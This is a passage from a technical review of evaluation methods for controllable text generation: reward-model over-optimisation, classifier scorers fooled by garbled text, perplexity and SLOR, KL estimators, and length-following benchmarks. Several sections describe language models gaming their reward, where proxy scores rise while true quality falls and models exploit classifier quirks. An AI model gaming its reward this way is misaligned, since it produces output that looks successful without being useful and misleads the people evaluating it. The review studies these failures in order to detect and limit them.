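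A small rise in loss doesn't rule out serious harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter has at least a probability ε of accepting any given text, it raises the loss per token of an n-token document by at most −ln ε / n. A filter could therefore make every 100-token text about women 1,000 times rarer while raising the loss on those texts by at most 0.07 per token.

### Scores for broken text

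A classifier with no label for nonsense often gives all nonsensical text the same label. Bing and Shao (2026) found in *The Illusion of Control* that these default predictions can make a failed method look successful.

In one study, language models write restaurant reviews with a requested sentiment, gender of the writer, cuisine and tense. A list of numbers called the concept code specifies these attributes. Classifier inversion, one way to find a code, adjusts the numbers until small classifiers inside the system predict the requested attributes from them. The classifiers did predict those attributes, but the codes lay three to seven times further from the training codes than usable ones did. Given such a code, one model wrote "Class Sing Kid Class Kids Special Kids".

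The failure was clear when the benchmark's official scorers, a separate set of RoBERTa classifiers, were used to grade text written for 39 different combinations of attributes. Across five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 41%, close to the 42.5% expected by chance. The same method averaged 64% in a second test that used only one combination, a negative review of American food written by a man in the present tense.

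The texts in the second test were no better. On garbled text, the official classifiers tend to predict "negative", "male" and "present", so their defaults matched three of the four requests. Accuracy on gender was 100% in every run, while accuracy on cuisine was 5%, below the 20% expected by chance. A test with equal numbers of each label keeps these defaults from inflating accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts the same label then scores at chance.

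Another odd result comes from Bing and Shao, who used classifier inversion to write positive and negative Yelp reviews. A DistilBERT classifier scored the output 50.0% and a RoBERTa classifier scored it 91.6%. Bing and Shao attribute this to RoBERTa labelling garbled text positive by default, but their figures don't fit that explanation. RoBERTa labelled 83% of the texts meant to be negative as negative. If it had defaulted to positive, that figure would be close to zero and its average about 50%. The texts were clearly damaged, with a perplexity of 432 against 17 for a working method, but they probably still contained words that revealed the requested sentiment. DistilBERT's 50.0% looks more like the result of a default.

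As a further check, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 rated 60 texts from the smallest restaurant-review model, 20 for each of three ways of finding a code. It gave each text one point apiece for the right sentiment, cuisine and tense.

| How the method finds the code | Average points out of 3 | Texts rated fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts it from the requested labels | 2.45 | 20 of 20 |
| Copies it from a real review with those labels | 1.90 | 16 of 20 |
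| Classifier inversion | 0.80 | 0 of 20 |

Random guessing would score about 1.2 points. Classifier inversion can score lower because a text that expresses no attribute gets no points, whereas a classifier forced to choose would sometimes guess right. With 20 texts per method, the 0.55-point gap between the two better methods has a margin of error of roughly half a point, but classifier inversion clearly failed. The study had no human ratings to check the judge against.

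### Gold and proxy reward models

Tracking over-optimisation during training requires a large number of human ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided collecting them by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses to instructions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the language model moved away from its starting point.

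The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Under the first formula, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under the second, R returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

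The KL of best-of-n sampling is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 texts and 5.9 for 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than guessing.

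Two of their results affect how to read a reward–KL frontier. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL value that is safe for one method may be far too high or too low for another. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score reached at a given KL, but not the gold score. The penalty would therefore look like an improvement on a plot of proxy reward, but judging by the gold score, it seems to have had the same effect as stopping earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

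In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β (here the penalty on drift). Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

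The win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. Models with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the training data, then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of training preferences that the model ranked correctly had much to do with the win rate, so neither was useful for detecting the decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the good fit doesn't favor one explanation over another.

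Four years after the original study, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of KL depends on the amount of preference data. Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, and with at most K nats of KL, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

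σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound on K is the limit described earlier on selection from a bell curve. The other bound holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the training data contain no information about the quality of any others. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to any one prompt, and the best of that many random draws is at most about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above average.

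Preference data therefore have steeply diminishing returns. If p is 0.01, 1,000 comparisons justify a KL limit of about 3 nats, and a million justify about 10. With a thousand times as much data, the maximum gain rises by only 80%. Each doubling of a large dataset justifies raising the limit by about 0.7 nats. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the formula is more useful for deciding how the limit should grow with the data than for setting its initial value.

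Aouad and colleagues tested the relation with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relation explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The bound levels off as K increases, so it explains why extra drift stops helping but not why quality falls. The fall needs a further explanation, such as the flawed texts in the best-of-n example.

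### Why one classifier cannot reveal the problem

Over-optimisation is a growing gap between two measures, so a test that records only one of them cannot detect it. When a sentiment test trains a model on a classifier's score and then reports the same score, any shortcut that raises the score counts as success. If the score falls during training, the optimiser is failing to maximise it, which is a different fault from over-optimisation.

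Lu and colleagues, who scored their film-review test with SiEBERT, describe the ideal result as full reward with minimal divergence, "to avoid reward hacking". Low divergence limits how far a model can go in exploiting the scorer. But their plot of reward against divergence could not show whether a model had exploited SiEBERT, because SiEBERT was also used to select the preferred texts for training.

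Models that learn from a limited set of the classifier's choices, as in the DPO paper, are a partial exception. The learned reward is then a proxy for the classifier, which serves as the gold model. A falling curve of classifier scores can show that a method has over-optimised the learned reward, but not whether the classifier's scores still match readers' judgement.

The problem also distorts comparisons between methods. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) steered GPT-2 towards positive or negative text and measured the results with a DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2. The paper notes that two of the methods it was compared with, Quark and PPO, had used the same classifier in training. Their scores include any gain from learning the classifier's quirks, so Reward-Augmented Decoding may control sentiment better relative to them than its roughly equal score suggests. But its own reward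 model was also trained partly on SST-2, which may have given it a smaller advantage of the same kind over other methods.

### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy is a held-out scorer, one that was not used to train the model or to steer or select its texts. If the training classifier's control score rises from 90% to 99% between two checkpoints while a held-out classifier's score falls from 88% to 81%, the later model has probably learned to exploit the training classifier. A few dozen human ratings from each checkpoint can show whether it has.

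The held-out scorer needs different training data, even if it has a different architecture. Liu and colleagues trained against one kind of neural network and evaluated with another, fastText, which had learned from the same reviews. Both wrongly gave high scores to outputs with added words and swapped nouns. As a further check on the Amazon outputs, they fine-tuned a BERT classifier, which produced the same ranking as fastText: 70.4% for the model that swapped nouns, 57.6% for their final model and 51.3% for rewrites by people.

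Even scorers from different developers may share a weakness. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers to a request for the "greatest thing ever". The scores rose with the positivity of the word, but in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. If sentiment classifiers share such an asymmetry, adding another classifier will not reveal it.

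A held-out scorer also becomes less independent when researchers use it to choose a checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 1.2 points, the highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 2.2 points better than it is. A final evaluation therefore needs fresh outputs, and preferably another scorer.

Reading samples at each KL level can reveal shortcuts that no scorer has a label for. Twenty random texts from each level are usually enough to catch a common flaw. A flaw in 10% of the texts has a 12% chance of being missed, while a flaw in 1% has an 82% chance. It also helps to read the 20 highest-scoring texts, because texts that exploit the scorer should be more common there, and the texts on which two scorers disagree most. Liu and colleagues deleted the first word and scored the text again, which takes almost no effort and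 can be done for every output.

Repetition checks catch loops and stock phrases. Before their human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues discarded PPLM outputs in which, on average, less than half of the single words, word pairs and word triples were distinct. Discarding such texts makes a method look better than it is unless the researchers report how many they removed. Text with a high share of distinct word pairs can still be bad. In one of Bing and Shao's experiments, that share was highest, at 0.50, for the garbled output of classifier inversion, and fell to about 0.30 when a correction made the text more fluent and accurate.

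Some researchers change the training. Liu and colleagues added a second classifier that learned to tell the model's sentences from real ones, and removing the first word then lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%. For Amazon, they kept updating the sentiment classifier during training so that it would stop relying on words like "game". But a changing classifier can't provide a fixed scale, so they still needed a separate one to report results.

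Early stopping limits the damage if researchers know when to stop. They can't determine this from the training score or from a KL value taken from another method. They need to save checkpoints often, including several within the first pass through the data, and compare them using held-out scores and human ratings. If raters only see text from the final model, researchers may find that it is worse than it should be, but not when the decline began.

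## Measuring fluency, diversity and distance from the starting model

A system that writes only "wonderful wonderful wonderful" can reach a control score near 100%. Anyone who read its output would notice, but researchers can't read samples from every checkpoint of every method, so they report other measures alongside the control score. Perplexity and SLOR are proxies for fluency, distinct-n measures diversity, and KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from the reference model.

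### Perplexity, SLOR and distinct-n

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text S with |S| tokens and a scoring model M,

PPL(S) = exp( −ln p_M(S) / |S| )

where p_M(S) is the product of the probabilities that M gives to the tokens. If M gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values usually count as more fluent.

But a text can be unpredictable and still read well. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.2 each. If the tenth is a common word with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 5.4. If it is a film director's unusual name, with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity doubles to 10.7.

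SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for rare words:

SLOR(S) = ( ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S) ) / |S|

Here p_u(S) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without any context. A higher SLOR is better. If the common word makes up one in 1,000 tokens of ordinary text and the director's name one in a million, each is 100 times as likely in its sentence as in general, so the two sentences have the same SLOR.

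Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of them. "A wonderful film, a wonderful film, a wonderful film" has eight word pairs, of which three are different, so its distinct-2 is 3/8, or 37.5%. "The acting was wonderful and the ending surprised me" also has eight pairs, all different, so its distinct-2 is 100%.

Researchers can calculate distinct-n for each text and average the results, or pool all of a system's texts and calculate it once. A hundred copies of a sentence with no repeated word pairs would have an average distinct-2 of 100% but a pooled distinct-2 of 1%. Pooled values also fall as the collection grows, because pairs such as "of the" recur, so a fair comparison needs equal amounts of text.

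### Where the fluency measures fail

Lorandi and Belz computed these measures for the systems they compared. In the table, BOLT adds learned biases to the token scores, and CAT-PAW varies the strength of steering from token to token. Falcon and LLaMa2 are general language models that received only a written request, without examples.

| System | Control score | Perplexity | SLOR | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
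| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 75 | 12.01 | 39% |
| DisCup | 91.5% | 118 | 11.43 | 53% |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 99 | 11.55 | 63% |
| LLaMa2 70B | 90.7% | 47 | 12.93 | 32% |
| Falcon 40B | 79.8% | 1,911 | 12.66 | 33% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 30 | 12.90 | 33% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | 17 | 13.23 | 43% |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 129 | 10.69 | 34% |
| DExperts | 50.4% | 65 | 11.92 | 56% |

No system scores best on every measure. DExperts has the second-highest distinct-2, but its control score is at chance, the same as a model with no steering would get. A system that doesn't do the task can easily score well on the measures reported alongside control.

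Lower perplexity and higher SLOR are both better, so their correlation would be close to −1 if they measured the same thing. Across all systems, the Pearson correlation is −0.07. Without the two prompted models it is −0.98, and the other seven systems are in the same order on both measures, except that Prior CTG and DExperts swap places.

Lorandi and Belz suggest that the scoring model gives low probabilities to good but less common text, and that SLOR fixes this by accounting for word frequency. Falcon's perplexity is 64 times PPLM's, while their SLOR values are close. Word frequency alone can hardly explain this difference, because Falcon's typical token would have to be roughly 50 times as rare as PPLM's.

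Averaging may be part of the reason. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 200,000, the mean is about 2,020. A stray string of symbols could produce a value that high. SLOR uses logarithms, so one such text affects its average much less. Reporting the median perplexity, or averaging the logarithms before converting back, would show whether a few texts are responsible.

Perplexity also depends on how a model samples its tokens. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng et al., 2022), which introduced CAT-PAW, reports results for an unsteered GPT-2. When the model sampled from the 10 most likely tokens at each step, its text had a perplexity of 21.8 and a distinct-2 of 66%. When it sampled from the top 200, perplexity rose to 58.0 and distinct-2 to 81%. A steering method can therefore look fluent simply because its developers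 sampled from only a few of the most likely tokens.

Their human ratings don't follow perplexity closely either. At the settings chosen for human evaluation, PPLM's text had a perplexity of 36 and an average fluency rating of 2.73 out of 5, while DExperts' text had a perplexity of 59 and a rating of 3.46. Raters saw each method's texts in a separate batch, so the ratings are only roughly comparable.

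Very low perplexity can be a sign of repetitive text. After a text has repeated "wonderful" a few times, a language model assigns a high probability to the word appearing again. If that probability is 0.9 for each further repetition, the perplexity of that stretch is only about 1.1. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Holtzman and colleagues on this weakness of perplexity, and use distinct-n to detect repetition.

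SLOR does not prevent this problem. If "wonderful" makes up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text and the language model gives each repetition a probability of 0.9, each one adds ln(0.9/0.0001), or 9.1, to the sum that SLOR averages. Ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20 and a typical token frequency of one in 1,000 adds only ln 50, or 3.9, per token.

In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, CTRL, a model trained to follow control codes placed before the text, had the lowest perplexity (17.9) and the highest SLOR (14.98), but its distinct-2 was 4.2%, while every other system's was above 31%. Lorandi and Belz take the high SLOR as a sign that CTRL's outputs are still fairly fluent. They may be, but repetition alone could produce the same scores.

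High diversity can also go with poor fluency, as in the garbled texts described earlier. When the systems had to include given keywords, BOLT had by far the highest distinct-2 (82.8%) and the lowest SLOR (9.07).

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Researchers estimate KL divergence from texts sampled from the trained model, because averaging over every possible text is infeasible. The simplest estimate is the average of −ln r over the samples, where r is a text's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. This estimate is correct on average, but individual values of −ln r are often negative, so the average over a few samples can be negative too, even though the true KL divergence never is.

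Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares this estimator, k1, with two alternatives:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

| Sampled text | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely under the trained model (r = 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Half as likely under the trained model (r = 2) | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Over samples from the trained model, r normally averages 1, so the extra term r − 1 in k3 does not change the estimate's average. This term rises as −ln r falls, which cancels some of the noise. k3 is also never negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1.

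Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At that spread, getting the standard error down to 10% of the true KL would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k3 was only slightly less noisy than k1 (1.7 times the true KL, compared with 2 times), and k2 was 25% too high on average.

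The bias of k2 grows quickly as the true KL increases. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the average of k2 as half the variance of ln r plus half the square of the true KL. For whole texts, k2 would therefore average at least 4.5 when the true KL is 3 nats, and at least 72 when it is 12 nats. It is better suited to single tokens, where the divergence is usually small.

The variance of the third estimator, k3, can be unbounded and is not guaranteed to be lower than k1's, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. This can matter in sentiment control. Suppose the reference model writes positive reviews half the time, the trained model does so 99.9% of the time, and nothing else has changed. The true KL is 0.69 nats. Each positive review gives a k1 value of 0.69 but a k3 value of only 0.19. The one review in 1,000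 that is negative gives a k3 value of 493, which brings the average back to 0.69.

A sample of 100 reviews has a 90% chance of containing no negative reviews, in which case k3 would underestimate the drift by more than two-thirds. If the trained model never wrote negative reviews at all, k3 would be wrong however large the sample, because r would average 0.5 instead of 1.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator. At each position in a sampled text, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, computes the exact KL divergence between them, and adds up the results:

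Σ_t Σ_v π(v | earlier tokens) · ln( π(v | earlier tokens) / π_ref(v | earlier tokens) )

Here t runs over positions and v over the vocabulary. The estimate varies only with which texts the model writes. It is unbiased, never negative, and never noisier than k1. It needs no extra computation, since both models already produce these probabilities. Amini and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 models trained to write positive film reviews, where it gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared.

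All these estimators need text sampled from the trained model. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 is still a non-negative measure of difference but doesn't estimate KL divergence in either direction. Scoring a fixed set of human-written reviews would break this requirement, as would sampling from only the 10 most likely tokens while using the full model's probabilities in the formula.

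### When the penalty in training is not the KL on the plot

An estimator can measure KL correctly and still be a bad training penalty. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that changing a model's weights alters both the probabilities in the formula and the texts the model samples. Many programs differentiate the estimate directly, which accounts only for the change in probabilities.

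Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds noise and does nothing to limit drift. Differentiating k3 pushes the model to reduce the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, which leads to a different best model. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient for a single token, although k2 is the only one of the three that is a biased estimate of the divergence. Even with k2, adding up the penalties token by token ignores how an early token affects later ones.

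Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four set-ups by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Subtracted from the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 | Added to the loss | Biased | Unstable |
| k3 | Subtracted from the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Added to the loss | Biased | Stable |

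The unbiased version also gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. These were reasoning tasks with checkable answers, so the size of the benefit may differ for sentiment.

Two papers can report the same β but penalise drift quite differently. The KL values on a reward–KL plot should come from fresh samples and the same estimator for all methods, regardless of how each method estimated KL in training.

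### Totals, averages and direction

The KL divergence between a model and its reference model over a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 1 nat over 50 tokens and 4 nats over 200. If training makes the model write longer texts, the total rises even if the divergence per token stays the same.

Ranking methods by total drift can give a different order from ranking them by drift per token. A method with 50-token outputs and a total of 1 nat has drifted less per text than one with 200-token outputs and a total of 2 nats, but more per token (0.02 nats against 0.01). Totals suit a reward that applies to whole texts, because the objective behind PPO and DPO subtracts the total from that reward. Per-token averages help show whether the model has changed its word choices or only the length of its outputs.

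There are also two ways to compute the average per token. *KDRL* (2025), which trains reasoning models, divides the sum over a batch of outputs by the total number of tokens. Others might average within each text first, then across texts. If one text has 10 tokens and another has 100, and each totals 1 nat, the first method gives 0.018 and the second 0.055.

The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. The version used so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's texts, and most papers call it the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's texts. Tang and Munos call the second one "reverse", so it's safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

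In the earlier example, where the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 99.9%, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 2.8. If the trained model never wrote a negative review, the reverse KL would still be only 0.69, but the forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL thus rises little when a model stops producing one kind of text entirely. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute a loss of diversity under DPO to this property and add a forward KL term for each token. In a sentiment test, however, the model is supposed to stop writing negative reviews, so reverse KL seems the better measure of unwanted drift.

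### What a KL value leaves out

KL divergence measures changes in probability, regardless of what the texts are like. Suppose 5% of the reference model's reviews use British spelling and another 5% end in a loop of repeated words. One trained model always uses British spelling, another always ends its reviews in a loop, and neither has changed in any other way. Both have a KL of ln 20, or about 3 nats, although readers would hardly notice the British spelling and would find the looping reviews unusable.

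The total KL also doesn't show where in the text the drift occurs. One nat may come from 50 tiny changes in word choice or from a single decision, such as whether to write "not". *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a training method that learns which tokens to keep close to the reference model and lets the others move further away. On film reviews, its models covered a much wider range of KL than those of earlier methods, with competitive rewards. Human readers would need to judge whether the extra drift harmed the text, or it should at least be checked with fluency and diversity measures at the same checkpoints.

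### Reading a trade-off

Most steering methods have a setting that increases control but reduces fluency or moves the model further from its starting point. If each method is reported at only one setting, readers can't tell whether one method is better or its developers just turned the setting further. Plotting control against KL divergence from the starting model across many settings solves this, as long as the methods cover a similar range of KL. If one method's curve is higher at every KL, that method is more efficient on this measure. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much drift is acceptable.

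These invented results show how the order can change:

| KL per text (nats) | Reward, method A | Reward, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

B wins by 0.98 to 0.93 when the methods are compared on their highest reward, but A wins by 7 points when KL is limited to 0.5 nats. Comparing rewards at the same KL is fair at each level, but the winner depends on the level chosen, so researchers should fix it before they see the results or report several. Checkpoints rarely land on exactly the same KL, so researchers have to interpolate between neighbouring points.

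Gu and colleagues propose measuring the trade-off between control and fluency with a single number. They increase the steering weight from zero until the text starts to break down, plot perplexity against the average probability of "positive", and fit a straight line to a smooth part of the curve. The slope is the rise in perplexity per unit of control, so a smaller slope is better.

CAT-PAW weakens the steering at positions where the language model is unlikely to use a word with the requested attribute, and strengthens it where such a word would fit. The simpler of its two versions sets the steering strength using a list of attribute words, while the other uses a small trained network. The test used two hard openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 continuations of each.

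With the word list, the slope for PPLM fell from 137 to 57, so raising the probability of "positive" from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase perplexity by about 11 points instead of 27.

The slope doesn't show where the curve starts. Fudge, a method that steers with a classifier looking one token ahead, had the lowest slope of all, 18, when combined with the word list, but its average perplexity was 63. PPLM with the word list had a slope of 57 and an average perplexity of 28. Most of that difference comes from sampling, since unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 58 at Fudge's sampling settings. The slope also depends on which part of the curve the researchers consider smooth, and a straight line hides a sudden breakdown at high control.

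The two versions of CAT-PAW change places even within the same experiment. Gu and colleagues report the average over all steering weights and also one "best" point, chosen for strong control and a perplexity well below the fitted line:

| PPLM with CAT-PAW | Positive, average | Perplexity, average | Positive, best point | Perplexity, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 49.1% | 33.1 | 54.8% | 32.4 |
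| Word list | 47.2% | 28.3 | 57.5% | 36.5 |

On average, the trained network gives more control and the word list gives more fluent text by this measure, but the reverse is true at the best points. With only 100 texts per setting, differences of 2 or 3 points in control may be noise.

Two studies disagree about how the two versions of TDPO compare. Zeng and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that on film reviews the second version had a better reward–KL frontier than the first, and that both beat DPO. Christopoulou and colleagues later ran all three with the same starting model and classifier, but trained each at 17 values of β from 0.01 to 20. In their plot, the second version drifts slightly further from the starting model than the first without reaching higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues had run DPO only at β = 0.1, and had varied a different setting for their second version.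 The wider sweep may account for the disagreement, though differences in training could too. It is still the better guide to the two versions, because testing more values of β is more likely to reveal each method's best trade-off.

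## Length as a control target and as a source of distorted scores

Length is the easiest attribute to score because a program only has to count words, which makes it a convenient target for testing alignment methods. It also affects scores meant to measure other things. Reward models and language-model judges have often favoured longer answers, and a sentiment classifier's label can depend on the length of the text.

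### Units, limits and success rules

A length count is exact only after someone has chosen a unit and a rule for counting it. "It's a state-of-the-art thriller" has four words if a program splits text at spaces and seven if it also splits at hyphens. It has 32 characters with spaces and 29 without. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens for a particular model. If one model's tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per English word and another's uses 1.5, a 1,000-token reply has about 770 words if it comes from the first model and 670 if it comes from the second.

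A limit on output length can determine the result of a length test regardless of the model. At 1.3 tokens per word, a limit of 130 tokens stops every reply at about 100 words, so every model passes a test of "at most 100 words" and fails one of "at least 200 words". The limit should be well above the longest target, and researchers should report how many replies reached it.

The success rule can matter even more. Suppose a system gets three requests for 100 words and writes 96, 104 and 130.

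| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 of 3 |
| Within 10% of the target | 2 of 3 |
| At most 100 words | 1 of 3 |
| At least 100 words | 2 of 3 |
| Mean error, with its sign | +10 words |
| Mean absolute error | 12.7 words |

An upper limit is the weakest of these tests, since an empty reply passes it. The average signed error shows whether a system tends to write too much or too little, but if the target is 100, replies of length 96 and 104 cancel out.

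Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, use a graded score instead of pass or fail. If d is the deviation as a share of the target, a request for an exact length scores

100 · e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100 · e^(−2d) otherwise

The three texts above score 82, 92 and 55, an average of 76. A text that is 30% too long gets 55 points and one that is 30% too short gets 22, on the reasoning that a reader can delete surplus text. An imprecise model can therefore score higher by targeting more words than requested. If the request is for 100 words and the model's replies are equally often 10% above and 10% below its target, it averages 71 points with a target of 100 words and 82 with a target of 111.

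Later papers have changed how the Length Score is calculated but kept its name. *LARFT* (2026) describes LIFEBench's Length Score as the percentage of responses within an acceptable deviation from the target length. With a 10% tolerance, the three texts would score 67. *Length Value Model* (2026) keeps the tasks and targets but measures length in each model's own tokens, and warns that its scores are not comparable with the original scores.

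### How well models follow length instructions

LIFEBench has 360 tasks, such as answering questions and writing stories, half in English and half in Chinese. Each task comes with ten targets from 16 to 8,192 and three kinds of instruction, for a total of 10,800 requests. The unit is words in English and characters in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models, and these four show the pattern:

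| Model | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Only three models reached 60 on exact length targets, while 19 scored above 90 on upper limits. Models tended to stop early when asked for long texts, which an upper limit doesn't penalise. Zhang and colleagues found that models' estimates of how many words they had written were inaccurate, which may partly explain the low scores on exact targets.

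Two length measures can rank models differently on the same outputs. Doubao 1.5 Pro missed exact length targets by 23% on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning missed them by 33%, but Claude scored higher, 61.3 to 48.7. This can happen because a few very long replies raise the average deviation a lot but lower the score only a little.

The unit of length may matter too. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed a single instruction about the number of sentences 73% of the time, compared with 81% for characters and 87% for paragraphs. Targets in different units may not be equally difficult, though, so these figures don't show that sentences are harder to count.

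Those models are now old. The best current ones can reach an exact count if a program reports how far off they are. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models 480 tasks, each with an exact word count and required words or phrases. After each failed draft, a program reported the current count, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times.

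| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% |

These rates include successes after revision, so they are a poor measure of first drafts. Writing to a target length and revising a draft to reach it seem to be separate skills. Qwen3 32B scored 57.6 on LIFEBench's exact length targets and Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.1, but Llama did far better than Qwen when both could revise.

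The two tests differ in other ways, but Jiang and colleagues also had Llama and three other small models revise the same drafts. Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than those of the other three. Another model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged when asked to do anything from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Failed runs often returned to an exact copy of an earlier draft.

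Current models also differ widely on longer texts. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had models write briefs under a length cap. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's capped briefs averaged about 2,300 words and ranged from 2,146 to 2,504. Without the cap, its briefs ran to about 7,100 words. Claude Opus 5's capped briefs ran to about 3,700 words and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to about 5,200.

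The benchmark counted words before truncating the briefs. Counting afterwards would have hidden the longest overruns. Effort settings also affect length. Under the cap, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,600 words at low effort and 2,300 at high effort.

### Length as a known reward

Length can serve as the reward in an alignment experiment, as a sentiment classifier's score does in the film-review test. Measuring length requires no trained scorer, and researchers can always check the true value. If the reward is for brevity, a model can get the highest score by writing nothing.

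Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, used length to find out when two features of a training method matter. One is on-policy sampling, which means training on fresh text from the current model. The other is a negative gradient, which means actively lowering the probability of worse texts. PPO has both features, while standard DPO has only the negative gradient. They set three tasks:

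| Task | Preferred text | Does the reference model often write the ideal length? | Do the training pairs resemble its usual output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | No | Yes |
| Mode Length | The one closer to the average length | Yes | Yes |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | No | No, most texts are cut short |

Comparing Min Length with Mode Length isolates the effect of where the best texts lie. Min Length and Skew Length have the same goal but different training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the data.

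When the ideal length was rare, both features helped. PPO reached shorter texts when it refreshed its samples more often, and DPO did much better than fine-tuning on the preferred texts alone. A version of DPO that kept generating new pairs did best. On Mode Length, the choice of method made little difference, so a researcher who tested only that task would have concluded that the methods were equally good.

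PPO was training against a reward model that was learned from the pairs and could have been wrong. But the researchers could count output length and confirm that the real goal was improving too. They then used two general preference datasets to compare DPO with fine-tuning on preferred texts. DPO again gained more, this time as measured by learned reward models.

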